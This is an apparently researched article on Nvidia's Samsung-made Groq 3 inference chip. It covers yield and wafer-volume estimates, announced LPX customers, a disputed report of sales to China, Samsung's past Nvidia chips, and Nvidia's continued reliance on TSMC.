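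This argument has limits, because memory cells make up only part of the chip. Its 500 MB amounts to 4 billion bits, which would cover about 84 square millimetres at TSMC's 5nm cell size. Patel and colleagues describe the Groq 3 as close to the largest chip that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, about 858 square millimetres, so the bare cells would fill only about a tenth of it. Real memory also needs a good deal of room for the circuits that read and write it, particularly when it has to be this fast, and Patel and colleagues say that SRAM occupies a significant share of the chip. Still, the rest of the chip would shrink on a newer process, and the whole chip would probably use less power. Using 4nm is therefore a disadvantage for the Groq 3, but it would be a bigger one for a GPU, which devotes much more of its area to arithmetic.

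The links between chips seem to have caused more trouble than the memory. According to Patel and colleagues, the chip Groq originally designed for Samsung's SF4X process was its second generation, and it never went on sale because a design problem kept the links from reaching their advertised speed of 112 gigabits a second. They describe the Groq 3 as a third generation, designed without Nvidia, in which the problem appears to be gone. More Than Moore wasn't sure that the Groq 3 was a third generation, but also suspected an earlier failed attempt. If that is right, Nvidia sells a successor to the chip Groq had in mind when it signed with Samsung in 2023.

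The technical fit also doesn't explain why Groq originally chose Samsung. Patel and colleagues attribute the choice to favourable terms and investment, at a time when Samsung was struggling to find customers for its advanced processes. Samsung later invested in Groq's funding rounds in August 2024 and September 2025.

The best technical argument against the chip is its size. Defects occur more or less at random across a wafer, so a larger chip is more likely to contain one. A simple formula for yield is e^(−A×D), where A is the chip's area and D is the average number of defects per unit of area. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre (an invented number), a chip of 4 square centimetres would have a yield of 67%, and a chip of 8 square centimetres, about the size of the Groq 3, would have a yield of 45%.

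Chip designers can reduce this loss by including spare memory. SRAM consists of identical rows and columns, so they commonly add a few extra, which the factory can switch in when testing reveals a fault. If a quarter of the large chip were repairable memory, only defects in the other 6 square centimetres would ruin the chip, and the yield would rise to about 55%. Nvidia's technical posts on the Groq 3 don't mention spares, so their use here is an inference from normal practice. Press reports of Samsung's actual yields are a better guide than the formula.

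GPU makers have a similar remedy, which is to switch off a faulty core and sell the chip with slightly fewer cores. That would probably be harder with the Groq 3, because the compiler plans every cycle on the assumption that all the chips have the same working parts. But a faulty Groq 3 wastes only a piece of a Samsung wafer, while a packaging failure in a GPU can waste expensive HBM along with the processor.

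## From the announcement to full production

In March, Nvidia used the terms "volume production" and "full production" to refer to the Groq 3 chip. On 24 August, it announced that the LPX rack was "now in full production". Customers buy the rack, which includes the power supply, cooling and cabling.

The rack that Artificial Analysis tested on 21 August used chips whose wafers Samsung must have started by May, because a wafer spends about three months in the factory. *엔비디아 자율주행칩 품는 삼성 파운드리…TSMC 병목에 '흑자 전환' 전망도* (권, 2026) reported on 11 June that production of the chip was expanding. *Samsung Foundry begins full mass production of Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX chip* (Shaik, 2026) still presented the August announcement as the start of full-scale production at Samsung. Nvidia's redesign of the rack's trays may account for some of the five months between the two announcements.

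### What "full production" commits Nvidia to

The phrase "full production" commits Nvidia to very little. Like "in production", it has no agreed threshold, and the August press release ends with a page of legal text that disclaims most of what a buyer might infer from it. Under those terms, Nvidia offers the products described in the release on a "when-and-if-available basis", sets the timing at its own discretion, and accepts no liability for late delivery or failure to deliver. A customer's rights would come from its purchase contract, and Nvidia has not published one for the LPX rack.

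The same legal text protects Nvidia's forecasts, which it defines as statements that are not historical facts. But "now in full production" is a claim about the present, so Nvidia would have taken a legal risk with its investors if nobody had been building racks. It is reasonable to conclude that racks were being built, though the rate is unknown.

The Rubin GPU gives a rough idea of how long the next step takes. It was on the same list of chips "in full production" in March, and Nvidia began shipping the NVL72, its rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, four to seven months later, in the quarter that ran from 27 July to 25 October. Nvidia was still describing the platform's production status inconsistently in late August. In its results of 26 August (NVIDIA, 2026), Huang called the Vera Rubin platform "now in full production", but the list of highlights below described it as "ramping into full production".

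### Estimates of wafers, yield and price

The best-known volume estimate comes from DigiTimes, a Taiwanese trade newspaper. In *Samsung Foundry sees higher 4nm volumes as Nvidia ramps Groq 3*, Wang (2026) estimated that Samsung was starting about 10,000 wafers a month for the chip in August 2026, and expected the number to rise above 15,000 in 2027.

Samsung and Nvidia don't publish wafer numbers for individual chips, so reporters and analysts have to estimate them. They usually ask suppliers of materials and equipment and the firms that test and package the chips, because these companies need to know roughly how much work is coming. They may also subtract other customers' estimated use from the production line's capacity, or calculate wafer numbers from a forecast of rack sales. These methods can give roughly the right number, but the people who talk to reporters often have a reason to make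 an order sound large, and several reports may rely on the same person. A round figure like 10,000 could easily be wrong by a few thousand.

It could also be wrong by much more, because the estimates are hard to reconcile. 3DTested earlier described an increase from 9,000 wafers to 15,000 but didn't say what period each figure covered. If the figures are yearly, 15,000 wafers would be 1,250 a month, an eighth of Wang's rate. If they are monthly, the two sources roughly agree on the numbers but not on the date, since Wang didn't expect 15,000 until 2027.

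*SEMIFIVE begins HyperAccel chip production on Samsung 4nm as capacity tightens* (Wang, 2026) reported on 9 September that Samsung's 4nm line at Pyeongtaek was running at full capacity, which gives Wang's estimate some support. A large Groq 3 order would help explain the full line, but so would other work. The Korean company HyperAccel's inference chip had just gone into mass production on the same process, and Samsung also needs 4nm wafers for the base dies of its HBM4.

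A full line also makes the forecast for 2027 harder to meet. Samsung would have to make another 5,000 wafers a month, either by adding equipment or by giving Nvidia capacity that other customers now use. Wang reported that prices on the node were rising, as one would expect when customers are competing for capacity. The companies have not disclosed what Nvidia pays per wafer.

The evidence for the yield figure is weaker. DIGITIMES's *NVIDIA甫宣布Groq 3 LPX量產 三星4奈米LPU良率傳突破80%* (2026) relayed a claim from unnamed sources that Samsung had quickly raised the yield of the Groq 3 above 80%. It was published the day after Nvidia's announcement, when Samsung had good reason to want favorable news about its 4nm process published.

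A yield of 80% would be remarkable for such a large chip. If every defect ruined the chip it landed on, an 858-square-millimetre chip would need a defect rate of about 0.026 per square centimetre to reach 80%, a quarter of the rate assumed in the earlier example. The reported figure is most believable if Samsung can repair many faulty chips by switching in spare memory. The chip might also be somewhat smaller than 858 square millimetres, or the sources might have been describing a good batch rather than the average.

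### From wafers to racks

The number of racks produced per month is the number of wafers, times the chips on each wafer, times the yield, divided by the 256 chips in a rack. Nvidia hasn't published the chip's area, but Patel and colleagues describe it as close to the printing limit, which suggests between 700 and 858 square millimetres.

A common approximation for the number of chips on a 300 mm wafer, where A is the area of a chip in square millimetres, is:

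chips per wafer ≈ π × 150² ÷ A − π × 300 ÷ √(2A)

The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a chip. The second allows for the chips that the round edge cuts off. For a chip of 858 square millimetres, this gives 82 − 23, or about 60 after rounding. With 10,000 wafers and a yield of 80%, Samsung would get 480,000 working chips, enough for about 1,880 racks. Other assumptions give these results:

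| Chip area | Chips per wafer | Racks a month at 40% yield | At 60% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 mm² | 76 | 1,190 | 1,780 | 2,380 |
| 800 mm² | 65 | 1,020 | 1,520 | 2,030 |
| 858 mm² | 60 | 940 | 1,410 | 1,880 |

At 10,000 wafers a month, Samsung would supply enough chips for roughly 900 to 2,400 racks, and 15,000 wafers would supply 50% more. Yield affects this number far more than chip area does. Doubling yield from 40% to 80% doubles the number of racks, while going from the largest chip to the smallest adds only about a quarter.

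These are upper limits, because Nvidia also needs chips for its own testing and to replace failed ones. They also apply to a later date than August, because wafers started in August would have left the factory around November, and the chips then needed testing, packaging and assembly into trays and racks. Few could have reached a customer before December. Any racks that Nvidia shipped in the third quarter must have used chips from wafers started in the spring, when Samsung was probably starting fewer.

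A rate of 1,880 racks a month is about 430 a week. Huang said in March that Nvidia's supply chain could build "thousands a week" of Vera Rubin systems. If that meant 2,000, there would be roughly one LPX rack for every five Vera Rubin systems. That is high for a new and specialised machine, but roughly in line with his suggestion that some customers give a quarter of a data centre to Groq chips.

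The estimate is harder to reconcile with the customers Nvidia has named. At Wang's rate, Samsung would be making enough chips each month for well over a thousand racks, but by December only two companies had publicly said they planned to use any. Nvidia may have large buyers it hasn't named, or it may be building up stock before a wider launch. The estimate may also be too high. The public evidence doesn't strongly favour any of these explanations.

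### The announced customers

Nebius, which rents out computing power for AI, came first. NVIDIA said that Nebius "plans to bring" the LPX rack to Token Factory, where developers pay to run models on Nebius's machines. Danila Shtan, Nebius's chief technology officer, said customers would be able to use the rack through the programming interface they already had.

Accounts differ on how firm Nebius's commitment was. Wheatley (2026), in *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production*, described Nebius as the first customer to commit to the product. Peddie, in *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference*, repeated Nvidia's word, "plans". Neither the size of the purchase nor the delivery schedule was public, according to 권 (2026) in *엔비디아, '삼성 생산' 추론칩 '그록3' 양산 돌입…네비우스 첫 고객*. Nebius has probably ordered something, since it let Nvidia use its name in the headline, but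 the order could be as small as a handful of racks.

Nvidia said that Groq's own cloud business planned to be among the earliest adopters after Nebius. This is weaker evidence of demand than Nebius's adoption, because Groq already ran its service on Groq chips and no longer has the engineers to develop new ones. Groq had also just received money from Nvidia, which recorded a $2.9 billion payment to it in the three months to July, presumably part of the $4 billion Nvidia still owed for the licence.

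Techzine's *Nvidia expands Vera Rubin with Groq 3 LPX for agents* also names CoreWeave and SpaceXAI as first customers in its opening, but later lists different products for them. CoreWeave, another AI cloud company, was using Nvidia's Spectrum-X networking to connect its Vera Rubin racks. SpaceXAI, the AI business tied to Elon Musk's SpaceX, had chosen Vera CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run an agent's tools and code while other chips run the model.

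Nvidia's documents match the body of the article. The August results list the LPX rack and SpaceXAI's planned deployment of Vera CPUs as separate items, and 권 also described a large SpaceXAI order for those processors alone. In November, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, Nvidia added that NVL72 racks would soon come online at SpaceXAI, which its release spelled "SpaceXSI". SpaceXAI's announced orders did not include LPX racks, though it might buy some later. The confusion probably arose because Nvidia made several announcements on the same day.

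Samsung makes all of the LPUs, as 권 noted, so every LPX order creates work for its foundry, while an order for Vera CPUs brings it no Groq 3 wafers to make.

### The report of sales to China

Four days before the LPX announcement, Nvidia denied that it was about to sell the chip in China. The Information, an American technology news site, had cited two Nvidia employees in reporting that Nvidia would begin shipping small batches of an LPU for Chinese customers by the end of 2026, and that several customers had already placed orders. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies report it will ship Groq-based LPUs to China by year-end* covers both the report and the denial.

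The reported plan mostly involved software. According to The Information's sources, the Groq 3 already complied with US export rules, so Nvidia could leave the chip unchanged. But it works alongside Vera Rubin, which Nvidia can't sell in China. Nvidia had therefore rewritten the program that divides work between the two kinds of chip, so that the LPUs could work with processors that Chinese companies can buy.

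An Nvidia spokesperson called the report incorrect, saying "We have no LPU sales in the China market today" and that the company had no "China-specific LPU product" in its roadmap. Tom's Hardware pointed out that this denial was narrower than Huang's in March, when he called a similar story "totally false".

The reported plan could be true without contradicting the two specific denials. Orders for delivery at the end of the year would not be sales "today", and an unchanged Groq 3 with different software might not count as a "China-specific" product. But the spokesperson also rejected the story as a whole, and Nvidia's financial forecasts are consistent with that denial. In August and again in November, the company said it was assuming no revenue from data-centre processors in China for the following quarter. That would be odd if it expected substantial LPU shipments there, though a small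 batch might not affect the forecast.

Chinese approval was also uncertain. Officials there had blocked purchases of the H20, an Nvidia GPU designed to meet US rules, and had only recently agreed to let in some H200s, which are more powerful. In any case, small batches would account for little of the 10,000 wafers a month.

### Whether the racks shipped on time

Huang had promised shipments in the second half of the year, probably in the third quarter. That quarter ended on 30 September by the calendar and on 25 October in Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia does not appear to have announced a delivery of LPX racks to a customer by early December.

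NVIDIA's August results mentioned the product in a single line, which repeated that the rack was in full production but gave no sales figure. The headline of its November results said that a different product, the NVL72, "has shipped". *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) pointed out that the company gave neither the number of NVL72 racks nor their average price.

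Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter of sales. Nvidia sells the LPX rack as an extension of that platform, so the total could include some LPX racks, but it doesn't show how many.

Nvidia's silence about LPX deliveries is some evidence that few of those racks had shipped, because the company publicises deliveries when it can. In August it named five cloud companies with NVL72 racks running: CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius. It named no customer with a running LPX rack, even though Nebius was the first to adopt LPX. Still, a supplier can ship early units without a press release, and a customer may test them for months before offering a service.

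The GPU schedule may also have held the LPX rack back. For large models, the LPUs need Rubin GPUs beside them, and Nvidia began shipping the NVL72 racks that hold those GPUs in volume only during the autumn quarter. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reported that the largest cloud companies had Vera Rubin in use within about a month, half the time the previous generation took. A buyer with working NVL72 racks would have more reason to add LPX racks at the end of 2026 than in the summer.

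Huang's looser deadline, the second half of the year, runs until 31 December. Samsung and Nvidia had done the manufacturing part by late August, when a complete rack was working and Nvidia said more were in production. The third-quarter target looks doubtful if "ship" meant delivering to customers, but Nvidia almost certainly met it if the word meant Samsung sending finished chips to the companies that build the racks.

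## Nvidia's earlier and other chips at Samsung

Many reports treated the Groq 3 as a comeback for Samsung. SamMobile (2026) wrote that Samsung last made Nvidia chips in 2020, that Nvidia then moved all its GPUs and other AI chips to TSMC, and that now "Nvidia is back". TechSpot's *Samsung's foundry is booming as TSMC struggles with demand* (2026) counted Nvidia among the foundry's "new clients".

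Samsung lost Nvidia's graphics chips in 2022, not 2020. It kept making another Nvidia processor, and by 2025 it was reportedly also making one for Nintendo's Switch 2 console. The Groq 3 order brought Samsung a more prominent kind of Nvidia chip than it had made for some years, but it therefore did not end a long absence from Nvidia's business.

### The RTX 30 graphics chips

Nvidia split its 2020 generation of GPUs, Ampere, between two foundries. TSMC made the A100, the large data-centre GPU for training and running AI models, and Samsung made the GeForce RTX 30 chips, mainly for gaming PCs. In December 2019, Huang had said that TSMC would get most of the orders for the next GPUs and Samsung a smaller share. That contradicted rumours that Samsung would lead the new generation, according to The FPS Review's *TSMC Will Be Receiving the Majority of Our 7 Nm GPU Orders* (2019).

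Samsung used a version of its 8nm process that it had customised with Nvidia. Hwang (2020) reported in *Samsung to make Nvidia's latest gaming chips in stepped-up foundry business* that Nvidia expected the chips to be about 10% faster than others on the same process. Samsung was already using a newer 7nm process to make a server processor for IBM, and Bosnjak (2020) pointed out in *Samsung's old 8nm tech at the heart of NVIDIA's monstrous Ampere cards* that its latest process was 5nm.

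The specifications in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 30-Series Ampere Architecture Deep Dive* show how the two chips differed:

| | A100 | RTX 3090 and RTX 3080 |
|---|---|---|
| Process | TSMC 7nm | Samsung 8nm |
| Transistors | 54 billion | 28.3 billion |
| Chip area | 826 mm² | 628 mm² |
| Transistors per mm² | 65 million | 45 million |
| Memory | HBM2 | GDDR6X |
| Power | 400 W | 350 W and 320 W |

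Price was probably an important reason Nvidia chose Samsung. HWCooling's *Ampere deep dive* argues that the 8nm process gave Nvidia a much lower cost per chip, even though each chip had to be larger, and that Samsung was working hard to attract customers.

The companies did not publish their prices, but the table allows a rough estimate of the discount Nvidia would have needed. At the A100's density, the RTX 3090's chip would have covered about 433 square millimetres instead of 628. With equal yields, Nvidia would have saved money only if a Samsung wafer cost less than about 69% as much as a TSMC wafer. The real threshold was probably somewhat higher, because the A100 has much more on-chip memory, which packs more tightly than most other circuits.

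The other common explanation is capacity. Pirzada wrote in *NVIDIA RTX 30 SUPER Series To Be Manufactured By Samsung As Well* that Huang picked Samsung because he foresaw a supply bottleneck at TSMC. HWCooling doubted that a shortage of 7nm capacity had forced Nvidia into an emergency switch. Both could be right, since Nvidia could have planned around a shortage well before it arrived. Huang's comments in 2019, nine months before the RTX 30 launch, suggest that it did plan ahead.

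### Trouble with supply and power

The new graphics cards were hard to buy in late 2020. Industry sources cited by DigiTimes blamed the shortage on unsatisfactory yields from Samsung's 8nm process. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that supply was constrained not only by wafers and silicon but also by other components and substrates, the small boards on which manufacturers mount chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia on GeForce RTX 30 Shortages* also mentions overwhelming demand.

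Kress didn't say that wafers were plentiful, so her account is compatible with a yield problem. But Nvidia had said at launch that yields were great, and neither side published a figure. "Yield" is also ambiguous for this chip, because Nvidia could sell imperfect ones. The full design has 84 processing blocks, of which the RTX 3090 uses 82 and the RTX 3080 uses 68. At the earlier example's invented rate of 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 53% of chips this size would have no defects, and Nvidia could still have sold many of the others as RTX 3080s.

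In October 2020, *Nvidia to shift RTX 30 GPUs to TSMC 7nm in 2021* (Tyson, 2020) relayed a DigiTimes report that Nvidia was about to move its RTX 30 chips to TSMC. Instead, Nvidia gave Samsung a second contract in December. Industry estimates valued it at hundreds of billions of won, or at least a few hundred million dollars, according to *Samsung clinches 2nd deal to make Nvidia's latest gaming chips* (KED Global, 2020). Industry officials told KED Global that Nvidia favoured Samsung partly because it needed chips quickly.

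The second contract makes a disastrous yield less likely, but it isn't strong evidence of a good one. Nvidia may have needed more wafers from the only foundry that could make the chip, since moving it to TSMC would have taken too long to help with an immediate shortage.

Power consumption was the other complaint. According to Nvidia, the RTX 3080 drew 320 W, compared with 225 W for the RTX 2080 it replaced. The company advertised 1.9 times the performance per watt, but it measured this with the new card limited to the old card's performance. Tom's Hardware calculated that the improvement at full power was only about 35%, even if the new card was twice as fast.

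It is harder to say how much of this was Samsung's fault. Nvidia chose to run the cards at high power to make them faster, and it did the same with the A100, which drew 400 W on TSMC's process, up from 300 W for its predecessor. A better process would have allowed more speed or less power, but Nvidia might well have chosen speed.

### The move to TSMC in 2022

Nvidia moved its next generation of graphics chips, the RTX 40 series, to a customised TSMC process called 4N. Electronic Design described this as a major step up from the Samsung-made generation. The largest RTX 40 chip has 76.3 billion transistors, about 2.7 times as many as its predecessor, in a slightly smaller area. Nvidia sold it in a professional card that used 300 W, the same as the previous generation's card.

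The change cost Nvidia more per wafer. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Ada Lovelace Leaked Specifications, Die Sizes, Architecture, Cost, And Performance Analysis* judged that the increase in density justified the price. TSMC's process fit about 2.8 times as many transistors in each square millimetre, so a TSMC wafer could have cost more than twice as much as a Samsung one and still given Nvidia cheaper transistors. SemiAnalysis' sources also said that TSMC's process had a slightly better parametric yield, which is the share of chips that meet their speed and power targets. The difference was small even though TSMC's process was much newer, so density was probably a stronger reason than yield for Nvidia to leave Samsung.

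This doesn't show that TSMC was better than Samsung at the same level of technology, because Nvidia was also moving to a process about two generations newer. But Samsung had newer processes of its own by then, and Nvidia didn't choose them.

Samsung lost some data-centre work in the same move. The chip in the RTX 3090 also went into the A40, a server card with 48 GB of memory. The Next Platform describes the A40 and its TSMC-made successor, the L40, as designs for visualisation, rendering and inference. The A40 had about half the A100's peak speed on a common type of AI arithmetic (150 trillion operations a second against 312 trillion) and less than half its memory speed. Still, Samsung was making an Nvidia data-centre chip suitable for inference more than five years before the Groq 3.

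Hwang reported that analysts had expected the RTX 30 order to help Samsung catch up with TSMC. TrendForce put Samsung's share of the foundry market at 17.4% in the third quarter of 2020. By the second quarter of 2026 it had fallen to 5.9%. The order did not secure Samsung's position, though the later loss of Nvidia's graphics chips can explain only part of the decline.

### Orin and the Switch 2 processor

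Samsung continued to make Orin, a processor that Nvidia sells for cars under the name DRIVE and for robots under the name Jetson. Orin combines ordinary processor cores, a small Ampere GPU and circuits for AI on one chip, so a vehicle can interpret its camera images without contacting a data centre. It performs up to 275 trillion simple AI operations a second, and the robot versions use between 10 and 60 W. Ditty (2022) gives the manufacturing process as "Samsung 8nm" in an Nvidia presentation, *NVIDIA Orin System-on-Chip*.

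A table in Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Announces AGX Orin & Jetson AGX Orin Platforms* lists TSMC as the maker of Orin's three predecessors. Orin was due to ship in early 2022. Nvidia therefore moved its car and robot processors from TSMC to Samsung in the same year that it moved its graphics chips the other way. Wccftech took the choice of process as confirmation that Huang planned to give Samsung a small portion of Nvidia's orders.

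Samsung probably made Orin partly because the chip uses the same GPU architecture as the RTX 30 chips, which Nvidia's engineers were already laying out for Samsung's 8nm process. Car processors also change less often than graphics cards, because carmakers test a chip for years and then need a steady supply of it. Once Orin was in production, Nvidia had little reason to pay for a new layout.

The evidence that Samsung makes the Switch 2's processor is less direct. In May 2025, Bloomberg's *Nintendo Turns to Samsung to Make Chips, Ramp Up Switch 2 Output* cited people familiar with the matter who said Samsung was making the console's main chips. Nvidia designed the processor, and Samsung was reportedly making it on an 8nm process. TSMC had made the original Switch's processor. Engadget's *Nintendo is reportedly using Samsung to build the main Switch 2 chips* reported that Nintendo, Nvidia and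 Samsung declined to comment.

TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Scores Win Over TSMC with Nintendo Switch 2 Chip Deal* (2025) reported a suggestion that Nvidia had optimised the chip's design for Samsung's process. If so, the RTX 30 and Orin work would have made Samsung the easier choice. DigiTimes also pointed to stable yields on the 8nm process, a big change from its 2020 report. Yields often improve as a foundry gains experience, and a console maker needs cheap, predictable supply more than the newest technology.

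Bloomberg reported that Samsung's help might let Nintendo sell more than 20 million consoles by March 2026. By comparison, Wang's estimate of 10,000 wafers a month would give roughly 6 to 7 million Groq 3 chips a year at a yield of 80%. Nintendo's order did not necessarily use more wafers, because a console chip is much smaller. Given the size of that order, though, Samsung was probably making Nvidia-designed chips by the million when SamMobile announced Nvidia's return.

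According to the reports, Nintendo rather than Nvidia hired Samsung. But Nvidia counted processors for the original Switch as part of its own gaming business, so it may also buy the wafers for the new one, though the contract isn't public.

### The car chips announced in June 2026

On 8 June 2026 Huang met Jun Young-hyun, Samsung's co-chief executive and the head of its chip division, in Seoul. Farooqui (2026), in *Next-gen chips discussed at top NVIDIA and Samsung meeting in Korea*, reported that they discussed future chips. Jun said afterwards that Samsung was working with Nvidia on self-driving and Groq chips, using its 4nm and 8nm processes, and that the companies were also discussing the next generation.

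권 described this as the first official confirmation that Samsung was working with Nvidia on self-driving chips. It may have been Samsung's first confirmation, but Nvidia had named Samsung as Orin's manufacturer in 2022.

Jun didn't name the car chips or say which process each one used. The Groq 3 is on 4nm and Orin is on 8nm, so the statement could refer only to chips that Samsung was already making. It could also include a car processor on 4nm, which would be more significant because it would mean Nvidia had designed a new product for a more advanced Samsung process.

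Many of the claims about these orders were forecasts. Neither company gave a quantity, price or duration for the car chips. Lee Jong-hwan, a professor of semiconductor engineering at Sangmyung University, told 권 that the current volume was unknown but should grow if production went smoothly. He thought reliable production for Nvidia could also attract other technology companies. Observers quoted in the same article hoped for orders on Samsung's 2nm process, but those orders depended on Samsung improving the process's yield. Jun had confirmed only discussions about the next generation.

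TechSpot's headline said that Samsung had "bagged" Nvidia, Tesla and Qualcomm, but its summary, based on a Nikkei Asia report, described companies that had either placed orders or were negotiating. Qualcomm wasn't a new customer either, since it had signed a deal for 8nm mobile chips in October 2020.

### Whether the Groq 3 breaks the pattern

The Samsung-made chips are easiest to compare with the best data-centre GPU that Nvidia was selling at the time:

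| Chip | First sales | Samsung process | Nvidia's leading data-centre GPU | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 30 series and A40 | 2020 | 8nm | TSMC 7nm | Gaming, graphics and some inference |
| Orin | 2022 | 8nm | TSMC 4nm | Cars and robots |
| Switch 2 processor (reported) | 2025 | 8nm | TSMC 4nm | Games console |
| Groq 3 | 2026 | 4nm | TSMC 3nm | Fast inference in data centres |

TSMC offered some customers even newer processes. It was already making phone processors on 5nm in 2020, and by 2026 it was selling 2nm capacity.

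Nvidia has mostly used Samsung to make chips for which cost and supply mattered more than having the most advanced process. The RTX 3090 is a partial exception, because it was Nvidia's fastest gaming card and customers bought it for its performance. Samsung has not made Nvidia's leading data-centre GPU in any of these generations.

The Groq 3 fits that pattern in that its process is about a generation behind and it works beside a more general GPU made by TSMC. Its purpose is more of a departure. The A40 was a graphics chip that could also run AI models, while the Groq 3 only runs AI models and belongs to Nvidia's main AI platform. It is also the first Nvidia chip publicly known to use a Samsung process newer than 8nm. "Return" is therefore a reasonable word for Samsung's position in Nvidia's data-centre processors, which it lost when the L40 replaced the A40, but not for Nvidia's business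 as a whole.

The RTX 30 order was a stronger sign of confidence in Samsung than the Groq 3 order. Nvidia itself chose Samsung for that whole series, while it was already working with TSMC on the A100, and helped customise the process. Nvidia still left Samsung after one generation, once TSMC could offer a much denser chip.

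## How far Nvidia still depends on TSMC

The Groq 3 belongs to Vera Rubin, a platform of seven Nvidia chips, and TSMC makes the other six, including the Rubin GPU. Most customers will buy Rubin GPUs without any Groq chips, and the LPX rack needs Rubin GPUs alongside it to run large models. Samsung's work lets Nvidia sell more when TSMC has no spare capacity, but it would help much less if TSMC stopped production.

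### Who makes the seven chips

NVIDIA's technical guide to the platform describes all seven chips without naming a foundry, so that information has to come from other sources, which vary in quality. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* (2026) puts the Rubin GPU on TSMC's 3nm process. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) gives 3nm for both the GPU and the Vera CPU, but no process for the networking chips. Republic World's *Nvidia Announces Full Production of Vera Rubin AI Platform With TSMC Chips* puts all six chips other than Groq 3 on TSMC's 3nm process.

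That blanket claim is probably wrong for at least one chip. Chu and colleagues report that BlueField-4, which handles storage and networking, combines a ConnectX-9 network chip with the processor from Grace, Nvidia's previous CPU. Nvidia introduced Grace in 2021, before TSMC had a 3nm process in production. In its guide, Nvidia instead describes the BlueField-4 in its storage rack as containing a Vera CPU, so there may be two versions.

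Wccftech's *nvidia vera rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* names TSMC as the manufacturer of the version of Nvidia's Spectrum-6 Ethernet switch with co-packaged optics, which puts the optical links in the same package as the chip. Huang said in his March keynote that Nvidia and TSMC had invented the co-packaging process together.

| Chip | Job | Foundry and process | Main source |
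|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin GPU | Trains and runs AI models | TSMC 3nm | Tom's Hardware |
| Vera CPU | Runs ordinary programs and coordinates the GPUs | TSMC 3nm | Chu and colleagues for the process, Republic World for the foundry |
| NVLink 6 switch | Connects the GPUs within a rack | TSMC, process uncertain | Republic World |
| ConnectX-9 | Connects the GPUs to other racks | TSMC, process uncertain | Republic World |
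| BlueField-4 | Handles storage, networking and security | TSMC, probably a mix of processes | Chu and colleagues for the design, Republic World for the foundry |
| Spectrum-6 | Switches Ethernet traffic between racks | TSMC, process uncertain | Wccftech |
| Groq 3 | Generates answers at high speed | Samsung 4nm | Samsung's statements at GTC |

TSMC's role in making Nvidia's networking chips is more certain than the process it uses. TSMC also made an earlier NVLink switch on its 4NP process, according to Converge Digest.

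### How much of the platform Samsung could make

Samsung makes one design in seven, but that isn't a very useful measure because Nvidia sells the chips in such different numbers. In March, Huang suggested that some customers might add Groq chips to "maybe 25%" of a data centre, which gives a better idea of how large Samsung's share could become.

Groq chips would fill less than a quarter of the data centre. Huang said the other three quarters would be entirely Vera Rubin, and even the quarter with Groq chips would contain GPUs, because the LPX racks that hold Groq chips work together with Vera Rubin racks. If half of the racks in that quarter were LPX racks, they would make up an eighth of the data centre.

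Samsung's share of the silicon would be somewhat higher than its share of the racks, because an LPX rack holds more large dies (separate pieces of silicon) than an NVL72 rack. The NVL72 rack has 180 dies close to the maximum printable size, with two in each of its 72 Rubin GPUs and one in each of its 36 Vera CPUs. The LPX rack has 256 Groq 3 chips of similar size.

Counting transistors partly corrects for the older process. A Groq 3 has 98 billion, compared with 336 billion for a Rubin GPU and 227 billion for a Vera CPU. In a data centre containing only NVL72 and LPX racks, the shares would be:

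| Samsung's share of | If an eighth of the racks are LPX | If a quarter are LPX |
|---|---|---|
| Large processor dies | 17% | 32% |
| Transistors in the main processors | 10% | 21% |

These figures apply only to customers who want a lot of very fast output. Huang advised everyone else to stick with Vera Rubin alone. In NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), he described Groq chips as something customers could "bolt on", and said that "the vast majority of the world's data centers" would use only the NVL72. If the customers who follow his advice on adding Groq chips bought a fifth of Nvidia's racks (an invented share), LPX racks would be between 2.5% and 5% of the total.

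Wang's estimate of Samsung's wafer production implied a much higher share, roughly one LPX rack for every five Vera Rubin systems. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, might account for some of the difference. 3DTested's *How Nvidia's $20 billion Groq 3 LPU deal reshapes the Nvidia Vera* (2026) reported that AWS had announced plans to deploy Groq 3 chips alongside more than a million Nvidia GPUs. That would make AWS a third announced customer, along with Nebius and Groq. But the article doesn't give the number of Groq chips, and in August, when Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, announced another two million GPUs for AWS, she mentioned Vera CPUs but not Groq chips.

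Samsung's share of Nvidia's current sales must be smaller still. Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion (Shilov) of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue (NVIDIA) in the quarter to 25 October. Most of the rest presumably came from Blackwell, the previous generation of GPUs, which TSMC also makes. If LPX racks had made up a tenth of Vera Rubin sales (another hypothetical share), they would have accounted for less than 2% of data-centre revenue.

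### Splitting products and having a second source

Diversification can mean giving different chips to different foundries, or having a second source, another foundry able to make the same chip if the first cannot. Nvidia has split its products between TSMC and Samsung, but it has no publicly known second source for any of the seven chips.

Nvidia has more than one supplier for the platform's memory. Each Rubin GPU needs eight stacks of HBM4, which Samsung and SK hynix both make. Chu and colleagues judged in February that Micron was effectively out of the running, but TrendForce reports that Micron has since said it began mass production of HBM4 for Vera Rubin in the first quarter of 2026.

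This is possible because HBM follows an industry standard, so stacks from different companies fit the same GPU. It is still difficult because Nvidia asked for speeds well above the standard. Chu and colleagues expected the first GPUs to reach about 20 terabytes a second instead of the planned 22.

Processors have no such standard. Moving the Rubin GPU to Samsung would take the same kind of redesign as moving the Groq 3 to TSMC, and Samsung or another company would also have to package the GPU with HBM. The Samsung and TSMC versions would probably differ in speed and power, which would be awkward because Nvidia designs the whole rack as one system.

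Time is the bigger obstacle, because Huang promises a new architecture every year. Nvidia could probably redesign a GPU for Samsung in much less than Groq's 31 months, but if it started only after a problem at TSMC, the Samsung version might still arrive when customers wanted the next GPU. To have a useful second source, Nvidia would need to design each GPU for both foundries from the beginning and pay for most of the engineering twice.

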